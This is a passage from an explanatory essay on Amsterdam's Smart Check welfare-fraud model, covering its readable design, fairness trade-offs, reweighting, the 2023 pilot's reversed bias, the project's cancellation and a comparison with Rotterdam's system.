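g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here p is the estimated probability that an application deserves investigation, and β₀ is a starting value. Each f is a lookup table that converts one feature into a positive or negative contribution. For a yes-or-no question, g(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a total of zero means a probability of 50%. Some of these models also add terms for pairs of features.

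The features included earlier welfare claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. With invented contributions, one applicant's score might look like this:

| Feature | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −0.40 |
| Earlier welfare claim | Yes | +0.30 |
| Assets | €4,000 | +0.15 |
| Addresses on file | Three | +0.25 |
| The other 12 features | – | +0.05 |
| Total | | +0.35 |

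A total of 0.35 corresponds to a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.35), or about 0.59. Amsterdam investigated applications that scored above 0.56, so the model would flag this one. If a single address added nothing to the total, the same applicant with one address would score 0.52 and would not be flagged.

To fill in the tables, the training program builds many small decision trees, each using only one feature. It takes the features in turn and makes tiny adjustments, so the order of the features hardly matters. In tests on five datasets, Nori and colleagues found these models about as accurate as leading black boxes. That fits Rudin's case for readable models, although the team was testing its own software. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still describes the method as a leading example of a readable model.

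### Training and the first test

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. But the training labels came from employees' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective, so the model could learn the employees' prejudices. Another weakness was that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

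The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

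### Which group did the model treat worse?

Lighthouse published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The share of flags that were wrong is the wrongly flagged divided by all those flagged, or 13.70 ÷ 34.58 for Dutch applicants and 17.68 ÷ 53.04 for non-Dutch applicants. The model treated Dutch applicants worse on this measure, because a flag against them was more often a mistake, but it treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three measures.

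Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it saw unjustified investigations as a burden that the groups should bear equally. The city rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, because it thought this put too much weight on efficiency.

The choice matters because no imperfect model can equalise every measure when the groups differ in how many people really need investigating. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an equation:

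FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this equation, FPR is the chance that the model flags someone who does not need investigation, p is the share of the group that needs investigation, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of people needing investigation whom the model misses.

The published percentages imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this dataset needed investigation. Suppose that, in both groups, two-thirds of a new model's flags were correct and the model missed half of the cases that needed investigation. Among applicants who did not need investigation, a Dutch applicant would then have a 22% chance of being flagged (0.47/0.53 × 1/2 × 1/2), compared with 37.5% for a non-Dutch applicant (0.60/0.40 × 1/2 × 1/2).

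Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three fairness conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the predicted outcome. The result applies to people's judgements as much as to a model's.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. Amsterdam could also have equalised both its chosen measure and the share of flags that were wrong. If the model flagged 30% of each group and a third of the flags were mistakes, it would wrongly flag 10% of each group. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, the risk of being flagged would still be unequal, at about 19% for Dutch people (10 ÷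 53) and 25% for the others (10 ÷ 40).

Even a single measure, such as the false positive rate (the FPR above), can mislead. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a group's rate depends on how risk is spread within the group. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, about 403 had nothing to investigate, and the model flagged 177 of those 403, or 44%. If another 300 people with simple, correct applications joined the group and the model flagged none, the rate would fall to 177 ÷ 703, or 25%, but the same 177 people would still face an investigation.

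### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if they did not. For cases that did not deserve investigation, the city did the reverse.

Suppose the data held 100 Western and 100 non-Western people, and investigators had found problems with 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes each group count as 50 problem cases. Features that mainly separate one nationality from another are then less useful to the program for predicting problems.

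In testing, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and the model became much more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background.

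### The pilot of 2023

Sources give different dates for the pilot with real applicants. Lighthouse gives June to August 2023, the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

The bias reversed, and Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also increased the number of investigations, but its flags were hardly more likely than caseworkers' flags to identify applications that needed investigating.

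The city gives a more favourable summary on openresearch.amsterdam, stating that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It provides no figures there for these claims, while Lighthouse explains how it obtained its results and has published the data. The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which would have made a direct comparison impossible.

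The city may have been right to call the evidence on bias inconclusive. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a relative difference of 22%. With 1,600 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If wrongful flags were rarer, the same relative difference would be even more likely to arise by chance. Investigators also decided which flags were wrong, so their biases could have affected the figures.

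The increase in investigations is easier to explain. A model trained on data in which over half the cases deserve investigation will probably score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse thinks a higher cut-off could easily have solved this, but it found the change in bias harder to explain.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

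### A readable model and an unexpected bias

Because the reporters had the model, they could build an imaginary applicant and see how each answer changed the score. Inspecting a model this way can expose bad data as well as bad rules. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, studied the family of models that includes explainable boosting machines. On hospital data, one of these models showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332 on a measure of lung function. Someone had entered the average, 332, for patients without a measurement, and most of those patients were healthier.

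But nobody predicted the reversal in Amsterdam from reading the model. Its tables show how much having three addresses adds to an applicant's score, but the number of wrongful flags also depends on how many women with three addresses will apply and how many of them will have filled in the form correctly. The tables don't contain that information, so the city could measure wrongful flags only by running the model on real applications and checking the results.

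Leaving out gender and nationality also made the tables less informative about bias. Chang and colleagues trained several readable models on records of defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. Two of the models were about equally accurate, but one showed a strong effect of race and the other showed none, perhaps because it relied on correlated features instead.

Leaving out a sensitive feature can also make predictions worse for the people the omission is supposed to protect. On census data about income, removing sex increased a measure of prediction error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The effect may differ in Amsterdam's data, but leaving gender out of the model's features did not guarantee that it treated women fairly.

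### Gaps in the records

Smart Check was more traceable than most government models because the city had kept its code, several versions of the model and extensive documentation. The city still could not reproduce the original split of the data into training and test cases. A saved list of the cases in each set would have prevented this. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions.

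More seriously, the public register's entry for Smart Check does not give the pilot's results. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after cancelling the project. The entry lists the model as out of use, but still includes the city's earlier claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The entry describes the model's purpose accurately, but would mislead a resident who relied on it about the model's performance.

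### Tests on data the city could not release

Lighthouse Reports needed to know how the model had scored real people and what investigators had found. European data protection law prevented the city from releasing those records, so the city and Lighthouse agreed on another method. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse describes this method as the first of its kind, to its knowledge.

1. The reporters wrote the tests and sent the code to the city.
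2. City staff ran the code on the real records.
3. The city returned only totals, such as how many women the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly.

The totals covered eight ways of grouping applicants, including by gender, nationality and parenthood. For each grouping, the reporters could compare the model before and after reweighting, as well as the training, test and pilot data. Totals for large groups also reveal much less about individuals than explanations of single decisions, which can leak personal details.

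The method required the reporters to trust the city, which could have returned false figures. Lighthouse found no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. A sealed commitment to the data, like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for the visa lottery, could have let a court check later that nobody had changed the records. The reporters also got answers only to the questions they asked. Separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants, for example, don't show how the model treated non-Dutch women.

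### The council that objected

In late 2021 the city's team presented Smart Check's purpose, data and bias tests to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city on welfare, and answered their questions. The council's members understood the system well enough to criticise it in detail, although openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* acknowledges that many residents find AI unapproachable.

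In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The team removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the pilot. The council could influence the design but could not stop the project.

The city's elected council also learned of the plan late, in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green party council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

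Individual applicants were in an even weaker position. According to the register entry, the model showed which data had led to a flag, and staff were trained to use that information. The entry does not mention giving it to applicants, who could have checked it for errors.

### Who stopped the project

Openness still helped end Smart Check. The city had stated in advance what the model was meant to achieve, so it could not easily present more investigations as a success. It had also tested for bias and published its fairness goals. Groot Wassink later told the elected council that other parties would have rightly criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm.

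But the journalists did not publish their analysis until June 2025, long after the cancellation. The immediate causes of the cancellation were the city's own measurements, an official with the authority to act on them, and the politicians he answered to. Earlier that November, De Zwart had also formally recommended ending the project. The city's results did not come from public disclosure, though disclosure may have made them harder to ignore.

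Some people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that cancelling the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose judgements were also biased. Women applying for welfare therefore still faced unfair suspicion, now from caseworkers instead of the model. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

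### Rotterdam's less open model

Rotterdam used a much more opaque model from 2017 to 2021. It ran 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, through 500 decision trees. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 welfare recipients with the highest scores. The reporters needed nearly two years to get the material for their analysis, according to Lighthouse Reports, and obtained the training data only because officials had accidentally left it in the code behind some charts.

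Rotterdam's developers had written a program to check for bias, but the city confirmed that it had not used the program. The reporters found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and young people, but without results by group they could not tell whether it was wrong about women more often than men. Feathers notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of the system only in 2023, six years after its introduction and two years after the city stopped using it.

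Rotterdam also suspended its model after internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove, so a city can stop a harmful system without being open. Amsterdam stopped after a pilot of a few months, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for four years. Openness may have helped, but Amsterdam's work also came after the childcare scandal, and its model screened new applications rather than ranking people who already received welfare. Because the cities differed in these other ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of openness.

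The Amsterdam case shows that a readable model, public documentation and consultation don't guarantee fair treatment, but it leaves open whether another year of work would have fixed the model. Other cities could learn more from their own pilots by having caseworkers assess the same applications without seeing the model's scores, and by investigating a random sample of the applications that neither the caseworkers nor the model flagged. They could then estimate how many errors both had missed, which they can't do by checking only flagged applications.
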